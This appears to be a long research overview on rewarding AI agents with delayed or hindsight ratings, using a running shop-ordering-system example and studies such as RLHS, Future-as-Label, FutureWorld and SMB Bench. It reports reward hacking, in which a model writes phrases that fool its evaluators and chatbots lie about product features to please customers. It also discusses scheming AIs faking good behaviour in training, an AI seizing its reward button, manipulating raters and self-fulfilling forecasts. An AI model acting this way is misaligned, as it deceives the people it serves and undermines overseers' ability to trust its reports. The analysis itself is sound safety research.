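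With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the same phrases misled most of them.

Showing the evaluator a few correct answers did help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave it the right answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. If the same holds for other work, a developer who can afford to have an expert check one item in a hundred should do so. Grade-school maths is an easy case, though, because an evaluator that has the right number can hardly misjudge a solution.

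Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied short stories and plans for AI safety research, which are harder to judge. A stronger model stood in for the human expert. Training on a weak grader's scores alone achieved only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for plans before the results got worse. They then trained the grader on the expert's written assessments and updated it as the agent changed. This achieved about 80% of the possible improvement for stories, with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than training directly on the expert's scores, and all of it for plans, with 10 times fewer. Graders trained only on the expert's scores were easier to exploit.

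### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction | Participants don't collude or share the same mistakes | Several answers per question, and about twice the computing of a model judge |
| Ruling out options | There is a fixed list of options, and specialists rarely exclude the right one | Several times as many labels, and far more when there are many options |
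| A critique for the rater | The critic knows more than the rater, and the rater checks what it says | One more piece of text per item, and the rater's time |
| Training with a critic | The judge can tell good objections from bad ones | More training steps, and work to keep the critic from fooling the judge |
| A model's own verdict | The model recognises right answers, and training stops in time | Very little, plus some true answers to keep it stable |

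For the systems that lose one order in fifty, peer prediction would mostly reward shop owners for agreeing about how the systems look. Ruling out options could help engineers find the faulty part of a system, but only after somebody notices that orders are missing. A critic that can read code seems more promising, especially if its objection includes a test that the owner can run and check without understanding the code. For example, she could place 200 test orders and count how many arrive. If the system loses orders at random, there is about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) that at least one will go missing.

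## How rating after the outcome changes what the agent aims for

The shop owner can notice a crash on a busy Saturday without a critic's help, so the developer only has to wait until after that Saturday to ask for her rating. The delay gives her better information and also changes which parts of the agent's knowledge are worth using.

### The agent's forecast of a later rating

When the owner rates on delivery, the agent gains by knowing what will impress her that day. When she rates after three months, training favours the action with the highest value of

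E[later rating | situation, action] = Σ P(outcome | situation, action) × (her rating after that outcome),

where the sum runs over everything that might happen in those months. The probabilities depend on things the agent may know and she doesn't, such as which cases the code leaves out. She never has to estimate them. She has to recognise a crash when it comes, and to mind.

The agent doesn't need to calculate probabilities to behave as if it were forecasting the owner's rating with its own knowledge. If code with a certain shortcut tends to get low ratings three months later, training makes the shortcut rarer, and the agent may learn to avoid it out of habit. A more capable agent might instead reason explicitly about what the owner will think in three months.

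The ideal case for immediate ratings required a rater who knew every relevant fact that the agent knew, but later ratings require less. The agent's expected rating again equals expected true quality if the owner rates honestly and has seen enough by then that the agent's private knowledge would add nothing to her assessment. A crash meets this condition fairly well, because once the system has failed, it hardly matters to her that the agent could have predicted it. Silently lost orders don't, because after three months the agent may still know something important that she doesn't.

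### The shop owner's preference reverses

Suppose the owner gives a 1 if the system has failed within three months and otherwise repeats the rating she gave on delivery.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Chance of failure | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Expected later rating | 0.70 × 4.5 + 0.30 × 1 = 3.45 | 0.95 × 4.0 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.85 |

A was 0.5 points ahead of B on delivery and is now 0.4 points behind, so the agent learns to build B even though the owner knows no more about code than before.

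The reversal depends on how harshly she rates a failure. If she gave a failed system a 3, A would average 4.05 and B 3.95, and the agent would keep building A. B has the higher average only if she rates a failure below 2.6.

An agent that knows more than these averages can do better than B. Suppose half of the A systems contain a shortcut that makes them fail 55% of the time, and the other half fail only 5% of the time. The owner can't tell them apart on delivery, so she rates both 4.5. Their expected later ratings are about 2.6 with the shortcut and 4.3 without it. The agent therefore learns to build the polished system without the shortcut, which is better for her than B. It could never have learned this from her immediate ratings.

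Later ratings are noisier, though, because luck now affects them. Most A systems survive and keep their 4.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the 0.4-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 150 systems of each kind, even if the owners make no mistakes. The developer needs more when failures are rarer. If two kinds of system both score 4 on delivery, but one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.1%, the developer needs more than 1,000 of each.

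### A late reward and a distant goal

Suppose the agent spends an hour building an ordering system for a shop, and the rating arrives three months later. The developer uses the rating to change the probabilities of the actions the agent took in that hour. The agent did nothing for the shop in between. It may simply have learned to write code that keeps working, without ever planning beyond the hour.

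By contrast, an agent that pursues distant goals chooses today's actions to bring about an outcome three months from now, and it would switch methods if it found another way to achieve that outcome.

People confuse the two partly because "episode" has two meanings. Joe Carlsmith separates them in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. The *intuitive episode* is the unit the developer calls an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation. The *incentivised episode* is the stretch of time whose consequences training can punish the agent for ignoring. In the shop, the intuitive episode lasts an hour and the incentivised one lasts three months. If the owner had written her rating on delivery and the developer had taken three months to process it, the delay wouldn't have lengthened the incentivised episode, because nothing that happened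 in those months could have affected the rating.

A late rating therefore pushes the agent to take three months of consequences into account, as the developer wanted. It doesn't directly push the agent to consider the fourth month, but the agent can still end up with goals that extend further. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. It could learn the goal of collecting gold coins for all time, which may earn just as much reward in the ten minutes.

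Late rewards are more likely to produce long-term goals when the work varies too much for a fixed set of habits to be enough. An agent that faces a new kind of business every day may score best by predicting what will happen to each one, and it can use that skill to look a year ahead as well as three months.

Selection can have the same effect. Suppose nine in ten candidate versions of an agent aim only for good results on the first day and take shortcuts that are discovered later, while one in ten aims for good results in the long run and avoids those shortcuts. Late ratings favour the versions that aim for the long run. They also favour any version that has simply learned to avoid shortcuts, so the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which kind she has selected.

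Tasks that affect one another pose another risk. Carlsmith describes a test by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent could each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treated each day as a separate episode, so an agent that ignored later episodes should have taken the point. Agents trained by a simple policy-gradient method did. But some agents trained by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, gave the points away almost 90% of the time. This is probably because generous days tended to follow generous days, so giving seemed to earn more points even though the algorithm ignored future rewards. Something similar could happen if an agent works for the same shop owner every week and her mood carries over from one rating to the next. Carlsmith recommends examining the details of the training process and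 testing for such effects, rather than assuming that tasks labelled as separate episodes don't influence one another in training.

Some researchers prefer to keep the incentivised episode short and rely on the rater for foresight. In MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which David Lindner of Google DeepMind discussed in an interview with Filan (2025), an overseer rates each step by how useful she expects it to be later, and the step's actual results don't affect training. The agent then has no incentive to use one step to set up a reward for another. The drawback is that the overseer has to make the forecast, which in the shop means relying again on an owner who can't judge code.

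### How long to wait

The wait has to be long enough for the important differences to show. In the example, B's rating overtakes A's once five-ninths of the failures have appeared. If failures are spread evenly over the three months, that takes about 50 days. A developer who collected ratings after one month would get 4.15 for A and 3.95 for B, and would still train the agent to build the worse system.

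A longer wait also gives events unrelated to the agent more time to affect the rating. The shop might change its staff or lose customers to a competitor, and the owner might rate the ordering system lower because her profits fell. If the agent keeps working for her, it also has more time to hide bad results.

The wait also limits how often the agent can improve. A developer can collect many ratings by running the system in a thousand shops at once. But if each round of training depends on ratings of the previous round's work, ten rounds with a three-month wait take two and a half years.

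The developer can set a different wait before rating each part of the work. The owner can rate the order screen on the first day and reliability after three months, and the developer can add the two scores. For consequences that take the longest to appear, it may make more sense to use the late ratings only to decide whether to keep an agent in service. That takes far fewer ratings than training does, and it puts less pressure on the agent to find weaknesses in the ratings.

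### Rewarding now and revising later

A developer who doesn't want to wait for the outcome can reward the agent immediately based on a best guess, then revise the reward and update the agent again as more information comes in. Cotra described this approach in a 2022 discussion, collected in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*. She expected companies to use it by default, even for tasks that last only an hour, because it would make their agents better at long-range planning without slowing training.

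In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, an action's update is proportional to its reward, so the developer can correct an old reward by adding the difference between the new rating and the old one. If the owner gave System A a 4.5 on delivery and a 1 after it failed, the correction is −3.5. Together, the two updates only roughly match what an initial rating of 1 would have produced, because the agent has changed in the meantime and may no longer build systems that way. If the training run has already ended, the correction can only influence the next model.

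Until the corrections arrive, the agent learns from the first guesses. If those are the owner's ratings on delivery, it spends three months learning to build A. A better first guess for A is 3.45, the average later rating. Systems that fail then get a correction of −2.45 and the rest get +1.05, which average out to zero with a 30% failure rate. If the corrections for some kind of work don't average zero, the first guesses for it are probably too high or too low.

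An agent that expects its ratings to be revised has a reason to accept a low first rating for the sake of a high final one. Cotra saw a benefit in this, since an agent has less reason to manipulate the person who first rates its work if others will audit that work later. But if the developer never stops revising ratings, the incentivised episode has no fixed end apart from the end of training.

Peter McCluskey had expected fast training to produce short-sighted agents. He replied to Cotra that revised rewards might make an agent care about outcomes months away. He thought that was fairly close to what would make it a major danger. Another commenter accepted that revising rewards would make an agent care about the longer term, but doubted that it would want the reward itself. It might instead want a long-term version of something it had been rewarded for, such as making people happy.

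A third commenter pointed out that a reward doesn't exist yet when the agent decides what to do, so the agent would more naturally become attached to things it can observe at that moment, such as a coin or a finish line. This objection seems stronger for late ratings, because nothing about November is visible in August except the features of the work that will cause trouble in November. However, Cotra's claim was only about behaviour. She argued that training would favour strategies that earn more reward in the end, and was agnostic about what the agent would value. No experiment in the discussion settled the point.

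### Training a model to predict the later rating

The best guess can come from a model. The developer collects finished systems with their three-month ratings and trains a reward model to predict the rating from the information available at delivery. The model can then reward new work immediately.

The model's inputs matter as much as the number of ratings it learns from. If they include only the screens that the owner saw, the model can do no better than give every A system 3.45, and the agent gains nothing by leaving out the shortcut. If they also include the code, the model may learn to rate systems with the shortcut nearly two points lower. Because training favours systems that the model overrates, the developer has to keep collecting real later ratings for the agent's newest work.

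The developer can also train the delivery-day prediction to match a prediction made after one month, and train that one to match the final rating at three months. This is the idea behind temporal-difference learning. If a system crashes twice in its first month, the one-month prediction drops straight away, and the delivery-day model can learn from the drop two months before the final rating. But errors in the one-month prediction also pass to the delivery-day prediction.

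With prediction, nobody has to wait for the consequences that the agent is learning to bring about. Carlsmith imagines a supervisor who foresees perfectly how many gold coins an action will bring and rewards it on the spot. The agent would learn exactly what it would have learned from waiting. He doesn't count such foreseen consequences as part of the incentivised episode, but notes that this is one way in which short episodes could train an agent to plan far ahead. (RLHS, a method that asks people to rate simulated consequences, also avoids the wait.)

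### Working out which step deserves the credit

A later rating covers the whole job, so it leaves the agent with a credit assignment problem: which of fifty steps caused the crash?

Early work on human feedback dealt with this problem over delays of seconds. In Knox and Stone's TAMER framework, the agent had already moved on to a later step by the time the person watching it reacted. TAMER therefore spreads each of her signals over the recent steps in proportion to the probability that she meant each one. For example, if her reaction takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, with all delays equally likely, and each step lasts 0.3 seconds, the step that has just ended gets a sixth of the credit, the one before it half, and the one before that a third.

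A TAMER agent chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards, because Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer had already considered where an action would lead. This works when feedback is delayed only by the trainer's reaction time, but not when she can't tell where an action will lead until she sees the outcome. If code crashes in the third month, for example, her reaction time doesn't help identify which line caused the crash.

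GRPO, the group-based algorithm described earlier, gives every step in an attempt the same credit when only the final result earns a reward. A useful step in a failed attempt is discouraged along with the mistake. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, refine this by scoring each action again once the outcome is known:

1. The agent finishes the task, and the developer records the final result.
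2. For each step, the developer measures how likely the agent was to take that action given what it knew then, and how likely it would have been if it had also known the result.
3. The second figure divided by the first shows how much knowledge of the result changes the action's plausibility.
4. The developer divides each ratio by the average for that attempt, limits extreme values, and multiplies the step's share of the final reward by the result.
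5. Actions taken from the same state in different attempts are compared, and the differences adjust the credit that GRPO gives.

If knowing the result doubles the plausibility of one of three actions and leaves the others unchanged, the ratios are 1, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their average, 1.33, gives weights of 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75.

Chakrabarti and Indurthi trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on simulated household tasks and on shopping in a simulated web store.

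| | Household tasks completed | Shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| RELACE | 96.4% | 79.4% |
| GraphGPO | 92.7% | 78.7% |
| GiGPO | 90.9% | 73.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% |

The other three methods also try to give individual steps their own credit. Their scores come from earlier publications, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. The lead over GraphGPO in shopping is less than a point. The tasks were also short, with at most 50 steps for household tasks and 15 for shopping.

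The weights have two limits that matter for later ratings. Chakrabarti and Indurthi state that the weights measure relevance in retrospect, not causal contribution, so an action can get credit merely for fitting the outcome. And if an attempt earns a reward of zero, every weighted reward in it is also zero, so the weights can't show which step caused the failure. A developer who wants to know why an ordering system crashed would learn more from an engineer's diagnosis than from the weights.

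### A patient principal who is no expert

In economics, a *principal* is a person who hires somebody to do a job. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a patient principal needs very little skill in judging the work. In *Reward button alignment*, he imagines an AI that wants only for its principal to press a certain button. She gives it $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from the same account. After withdrawing the money, she will wait a year before pressing, and use the time to look for law-breaking or "any other funny business". She alone decides what counts as funny business, so the AI should check with her in advance if it is unsure.

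She doesn't have to understand the AI's business strategy. She can see whether the money is there and hire competent lawyers and accountants for ordinary due diligence. The year also gives the police or an angry public time to discover what her accountants missed.

Besides patience, the scheme requires the AI to believe her promise, so Byrnes suggests that she first build a record of pressing the button when she said she would. The AI must also be unable to steal the button or manipulate her into pressing it. Byrnes admits that this is rather implausible for an AI that can make a billion dollars by itself, and suggests a smaller project, such as a successful app. He calls the whole plan terrible because a more capable AI would seize the button, but he argues that the plan could produce a great deal of useful work before then.

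In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more doubtful about learning from slow results. Training on them can take a long time because each round has to follow the last, and examples of long projects with known results can be scarce. Old records could supply some examples, since businesses have made many one-year plans and seen how they turned out. But these records cover other people's plans, so they show less about what would have happened if the agent had tried its own.

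Byrnes answers that an agent can carry out a long task without having practiced it. People went to the moon without millions of attempts. Somebody who has enjoyed a restaurant once can book a table there again and find another way there if the road is closed. In the same way, a few presses of the button should be enough to make the AI want more presses, and it would use its general ability to plan to get them.

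Carlsmith conceded part of this, for the case in which current methods prove broadly inadequate for automating sophisticated work. He and Byrnes disagree largely because they have different kinds of agent in mind. Byrnes assumes a future AI that learns somewhat as a brain does and can already plan well. An agent that has to acquire its skill from the ratings, as in the shop example, does face Carlsmith's shortage. Byrnes's AI also has a distant goal, since it works for years towards the press of a button, so his argument can't support the claim that late ratings are safe because the agent only learns to do short tasks well.

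Ordinary due diligence also works better for some kinds of work than others. It is easy to verify that a billion dollars is in the bank. Byrnes expects trouble when the principal asks the AI for a plan to make more powerful AI safe, because the AI could produce a plan that convinces the principal but doesn't work. Carlsmith observes that experiments help people agree on which work was good in the empirical sciences, while in philosophy or forecasting people mostly have to think and argue. A forecast for 2050 can eventually be checked, but nobody can use the outcome to rate the forecaster this year.

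### What raters get wrong once they know the outcome

An owner who has seen the results knows more than she did when the agent delivered the work, but knowing the results also distorts her judgement of the decisions that led to them.

Baron and Hershey demonstrated *outcome bias* in five studies published in 1988. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. People rated the decision higher when they read that the patient had survived than when they read that he had died, although the physician knew the same facts in both versions. Those who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

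Experts also let the outcome affect how they judge a decision. In a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in cases where a patient had been injured. When the researchers changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent, the share who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

Judging a decision by its outcome is plainly unfair to a physician on trial, but it is mostly harmless in training if there are enough ratings. An agent that recommends the operation to thousands of such patients gets bad ratings for about 8% of them and good ratings for the rest, so the average rating reflects the true risk.

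Rating after the outcome misleads the agent when the ratings don't match what the outcomes are worth. Suppose a successful operation is worth 5 points more than not operating, and a death is worth 40 points less. Operating is then worth 0.92 × 5 − 0.08 × 40 = 1.4 points on average. If shocked raters subtract 60 for a death, the average becomes −0.2 and the agent learns never to recommend the operation. A five-point scale can instead understate how bad an outcome is, because nothing can score below 1. Suppose a polished ordering system is worth 4.5 points to its owner when it works and 20 points less when it fails. If it fails 10% of the time, it is worth only 2.5 on average, but its average rating after the outcome is 4.15, higher than the 4.0 of a plain system that never fails.

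*Hindsight bias* makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it happened. Fischhoff (1975) had students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate the chances of four possible endings. Students who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average. Those who were told that the British had won put it at about 57% on the same evidence. For a peace settlement, the least expected ending, the average was about 12% among students who weren't told the ending and 27% among those told that it had happened. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias remained.

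A developer who asks raters whether a failure was the agent's fault will therefore get answers that make failures look more foreseeable than they were. Telling raters to ignore what they know is unlikely to fix this. It is safer to ask the owner what happened and how badly it affected her, and to estimate the chances of such outcomes from many cases. If the developer needs a judgement of the decision itself, she can ask somebody who hasn't seen the result, or have raters write down their forecasts before they see it.

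The owner also never sees how the rejected option would have turned out. If System A crashes twice, she doesn't know whether System B would have crashed once or ten times. In Baron and Hershey's studies of monetary gambles, where people were told this, they rated a choice more highly if the rejected option turned out badly than if it turned out well. Without that information, the owner has to compare the system with whatever she expected, and may give a 2 to a system that kept running on a day when any other would have failed.

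Rating after the outcome undervalues prevention most of all. If the agent fixes a fault before it causes a crash, the owner sees three ordinary months and has no reason to be grateful. Training can still reward the fix if the agent sometimes leaves such faults alone in similar shops, because owners whose faults were fixed will give higher ratings on average. That comparison is impossible when the agent gives everybody the same advice, or when there is only one case to rate, such as a company's decision to merge with a rival.

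## What experiments with delayed outcomes have found

Testing delayed ratings with real shop owners would require hundreds of shops and three months per round of training. Researchers have used quicker substitutes, such as simulated purchases and news events whose outcomes are known by the next day.

### Rating a purchase after its simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers. A customer chooses between three products, such as televisions, and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot can read a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask. Each training example has four steps:

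1. The customer talks to the chatbots of two online stores.
2. After each conversation, she buys one of the three products or nothing.
3. A simulator works out whether her purchase meets the requirement, and she learns the answer.
4. She says which store's service she found more satisfactory.

Leaving out step 3 gives ordinary immediate feedback. Llama-3.1-70B played both the customer and the simulator. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons for training, and did the same for chatbots that recommend restaurants and online courses.

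They associate each kind of feedback with a different value. The *foresight value* of a conversation is the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes when it ends. The *hindsight value* is the expected benefit computed by a simulator that isn't given the conversation. The chatbot's words affect what she buys in both cases, but in the second they can't affect how a given purchase turns out.

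Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 point to her, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. None of the three televisions has the 8K resolution she wants. If the chatbot claims that one does and she is 90% sure the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. An honest answer leads her to buy nothing, which is worth 0 either way. The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer on immediate feedback but lower in hindsight.

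Liang and colleagues measured the chatbots' real usefulness on a similar scale. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product they buy fails their requirement. If the product meets it, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. For example, if a customer needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

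They trained the chatbots with two common algorithms. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) trains the chatbot on a reward model's scores. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the chatbot to make the preferred conversations more likely. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small model, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1.

| | Satisfaction | True utility |
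|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, because no other result scores below zero. These customers were almost perfectly satisfied. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. PPO did more harm than DPO here, possibly because it lets the chatbot keep trying new answers and learning from their scores.

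The hindsight results were much better, but the chatbots still had faults. In one conversation, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770, but the chatbot told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it and its racks were adjustable, so she had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues attribute this to *partial hindsight*, in which the customer learns only about the product she bought. Satisfaction matched utility more closely when they tested *oracle hindsight*, which gives the customer full information, though real customers rarely get it.

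### Why an inaccurate simulator can still help

The simulator doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose it gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. The television without 8K resolution is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average instead of −1, and one with it is worth 0.6 instead of 1. Buying nothing is still worth 0, so the three outcomes rank in the same order. This is random error in the sense used earlier, and it slows learning without changing what the agent learns.

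The simulator's mistakes are harmless in this way only if the chatbot can't influence them. Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, because a chatbot's false claim about a television could otherwise lead the simulator to predict a happy owner.

Another experiment simulated the outcomes with a much weaker model, the one being trained. With PPO, the trained chatbot's utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 with immediate feedback.

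But a simulator that ignores the conversation can still make systematic errors. If it assumes that every television over $1,500 has 8K resolution, the chatbot will learn to steer customers towards expensive televisions. In these experiments a table listed every product's features, so working out the result of a purchase was fairly easy. Simulating how an ordering system will cope with three months of customers is much harder, and a simulator with no information about the shortcut in the code would predict the same results for both kinds of System A.

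### How much of the future the rater has to see

Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about raters who see only the first part of what happens. Suppose that each step after the conversation brings a reward between r_min and r_max, and that each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If a rater sees N steps, the difference in value she calculates between two policies is wrong by at most

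e = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This is the most that the unseen steps could add or take away. The theorem then assumes that she chooses between two histories by the Bradley–Terry formula. If the true difference in value is D, the probability that she prefers the better history lies between

1 / (1 + e^(−β(D − e))) and 1 / (1 + e^(−β(D + e))),

where the e inside the brackets is the error above, the other is the base of natural logarithms, and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. As N grows, both limits approach the probability for a rater who sees everything.

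With weekly steps, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and a true difference of 1 point, a rater who saw the whole future would pick the better history 73% of the time. After 12 weeks, the error could still be as large as 2.5 points, so the theorem guarantees only that the probability of picking the better history is between 18% and 97%. After 40 weeks, it is between 70% and 76%. The wait is longer when the distant future matters more. With γ = 0.99, after 12 weeks the unseen steps could still account for 88% of the largest possible difference.

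The theorem assumes bounded rewards, a discount, two histories that start from the same situation, and a rater who correctly values the steps she sees. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. An owner who watches for 40 weeks without noticing that orders are being silently lost doesn't meet it, so the theorem doesn't apply to her ratings. The formula also has no term for a simulator's mistakes, so the case for simulated outcomes depends on the argument about independence and on the experiments.

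### What happened when people used the chatbots

In a test with 200 people recruited online, half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Both chatbots were versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO. Each person received a shopping task with a requirement, asked about the products, made a decision and rated the service. Those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep or return it.

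| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05 points before the outcome, which is well within chance, and by more than a point afterward. A company that compared the chatbots by immediate ratings would therefore have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

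The test used only ten shopping tasks, with replies that Liang and colleagues had generated in advance, so many participants were reacting to the same few conversations. They were also shopping to meet an assigned requirement, with none of their own money at stake.

Training on shopping advice also affected the chatbots' answers on other subjects. On HaluEval, a test of whether a model can recognise invented information, Llama-3-8B correctly judged 57% of question-and-answer items before this training, 50% after training on immediate feedback and 58% after training with hindsight. In a privacy test, it refused 62% of requests for personal information before the training, 58% after immediate feedback and 71% after hindsight. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, changed less, rising from 68.5% to 70.0% with immediate feedback and falling to 66.7% with hindsight. Some of these differences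 may be noise, but most are in the same direction, which suggests that rewarding false claims about televisions can make a model a little less trustworthy in general.

The training used no ratings from people, however. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with real people on ten of the training tasks, with 30 people for each task, and the model's preferred store matched the majority's on all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few tasks, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 26%.

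The customer also always found out at once whether the television had the feature. In the terms used earlier, the feature was an experience quality with no wait. The experiment therefore supports the claim that informative outcomes can correct an agent's aim, but it doesn't show what happens when outcomes are ambiguous, slow or misleading.

### Rewarding forecasts when the event resolves

Real events can replace the simulator. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B to forecast the news:

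1. The developer picks a date and discards every article published after it.
2. A program writes a yes-or-no question about something that will be settled later, such as the result of an election.
3. The model reads the earlier news and answers with a probability, p. It makes four separate attempts.
4. A second model, which can read later articles but never sees the forecasts, decides whether the event happened.
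5. Each attempt earns log p if it did and log(1 − p) if it didn't, and GRPO makes the better attempts more likely.

This reward is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecast has the highest expected score when it matches the model's actual estimate. If the model's estimate for an event is 70% and it reports 70%, its expected score under that estimate is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3 = −0.61. If it reports 95% instead, its expected score is −0.93.

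The events resolved between a few days and several weeks after the forecasts. But Turtel and colleagues, of the company Lightning Rod Labs, used 5,120 events that had already resolved, so the training involved no waiting. They chose events that resolved after the model's training data ended, so that the answers would not be in that data.

The test used 293 later questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training reduced the model's *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, from 0.247 to 0.179, where lower is better. The typical gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events occurred fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. The trained model also beat a model about seven times its size without this training, which had a Brier score of 0.211.

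The untrained model's Brier score was hardly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question, and its log score was slightly worse (−0.72 against −0.69). Some of the improvement from training may have come from learning how rarely dramatic things happen. If 23% of the Metaculus questions had resolved to yes, a forecaster who answered 23% every time would have matched the trained model. Turtel and colleagues compared the model only with other language models, so it is hard to say how much it had learned about individual events.

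### A daily wait for the answer

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built a system that waits for real outcomes before updating the agent. At eight each evening, it gives the agent a set of questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be within a certain range. The agent has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The system stores everything the agent did, looks up the answers at half past eight the following evening, calculates the rewards and updates the agent. The reward is −(p − z)², which is also a proper scoring rule, where p is the agent's probability and z is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

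Han and colleagues trained three small open models in this way for eight days, with 500 questions a day. They tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and Brier scores and calibration improved too. On a separate set of harder questions, every model did better after training, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days.

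The agents could also read betting markets and forecasting sites, so part of what they learned may have been where to find other people's forecasts. That skill is useful for forecasting, but it gives less reason to expect that an agent trained this way could judge a new ordering system for which no forecasts exist.

Some outcomes were unavailable even after a wait of one day. Over five days, the system couldn't find an answer to about 36% of the questions at the scheduled time, because an event had been postponed or a website was slow to report it. Han and colleagues discarded those questions. If postponed events differ from those that happen on time, the agent learns from an unrepresentative sample. The shop has the same problem if owners whose businesses collapsed don't reply to a survey three months later.

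### Why forecasting is the easy case

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas doesn't affect the temperature, so one result is enough to score all four attempts at a question, or any larger number. In the shop, however, nobody sees how the rejected system would have performed.

For the same reason, Turtel and colleagues could train on old news. Last year's events are a fair test of any forecast, even one made afterwards.

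Proper scoring rules also lose their guarantee when a forecast can influence the event. Imagine that a bakery has a 50% chance of running out of bread tomorrow. If an agent publishes a forecast of 95%, customers rush to the bakery and the chance really does become 95%. The agent expects a log score of −0.20 for the alarming forecast, compared with −0.69 for saying 50% to a calm public. Training would favour the alarm. (An agent that can alter the record of what happened has a further option, which needs its own safeguards.)

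The two experiments show that models can be trained on outcomes that arrive after a delay, and that small models improve within days. They show little about whether a person's later rating would be as informative, because a rating, unlike a temperature, can depend on the person's mood, memory or understanding of code.

### Running a business for 90 days

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) of the company Oro AI studied an agent whose decisions affect what happens next. Their benchmark, SMB Bench, puts a model in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a simulated wholesaler for 90 days. Each morning begins with a new conversation, so the model has to keep its own notes. The score is simulated profit, with no human ratings.

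Some consequences take weeks to appear. A restaurant that receives less than it ordered gradually orders less. If deliveries are 10% short for three weeks, the wholesaler loses two-thirds of that restaurant's business. The model can prevent this by protecting an account, which means buying any missing goods locally at about two and a half times the wholesale price. The sales records are also misleading when shelves are empty, because they don't include customers who left without finding what they wanted.

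Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models for 859 quarters in total. Only three earned more on average than a fixed buying rule that keeps no notes, which made $6,412 per quarter. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749, and a program that followed experienced wholesalers' practices made $10,795.

The models often identified a problem without solving it. In 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries, nine of the models linked falling orders to their own shortfalls in 21.4% of cases. They wrote this down and also protected all six accounts within three mornings in only 3.7% of cases. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 quarters but acted in time in none of them. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, since a model that protected its customers from the start had little to diagnose. But the models also often failed to act on their own written demand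 forecasts, stocking less than 60% of the forecast amount in 79% of cases.

One model, Gemini 4 Argon, solved credit assignment by comparing accounts. It had protected two accounts on the second day and left four unprotected. By the morning of the tenth day, the four had roughly halved their orders while the protected two were ordering as much as before, and the model protected those four as well that morning. Without the two protected accounts, it would have been harder to tell whether short deliveries or a quiet month had caused the drop.

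### Training on the simulated consequences

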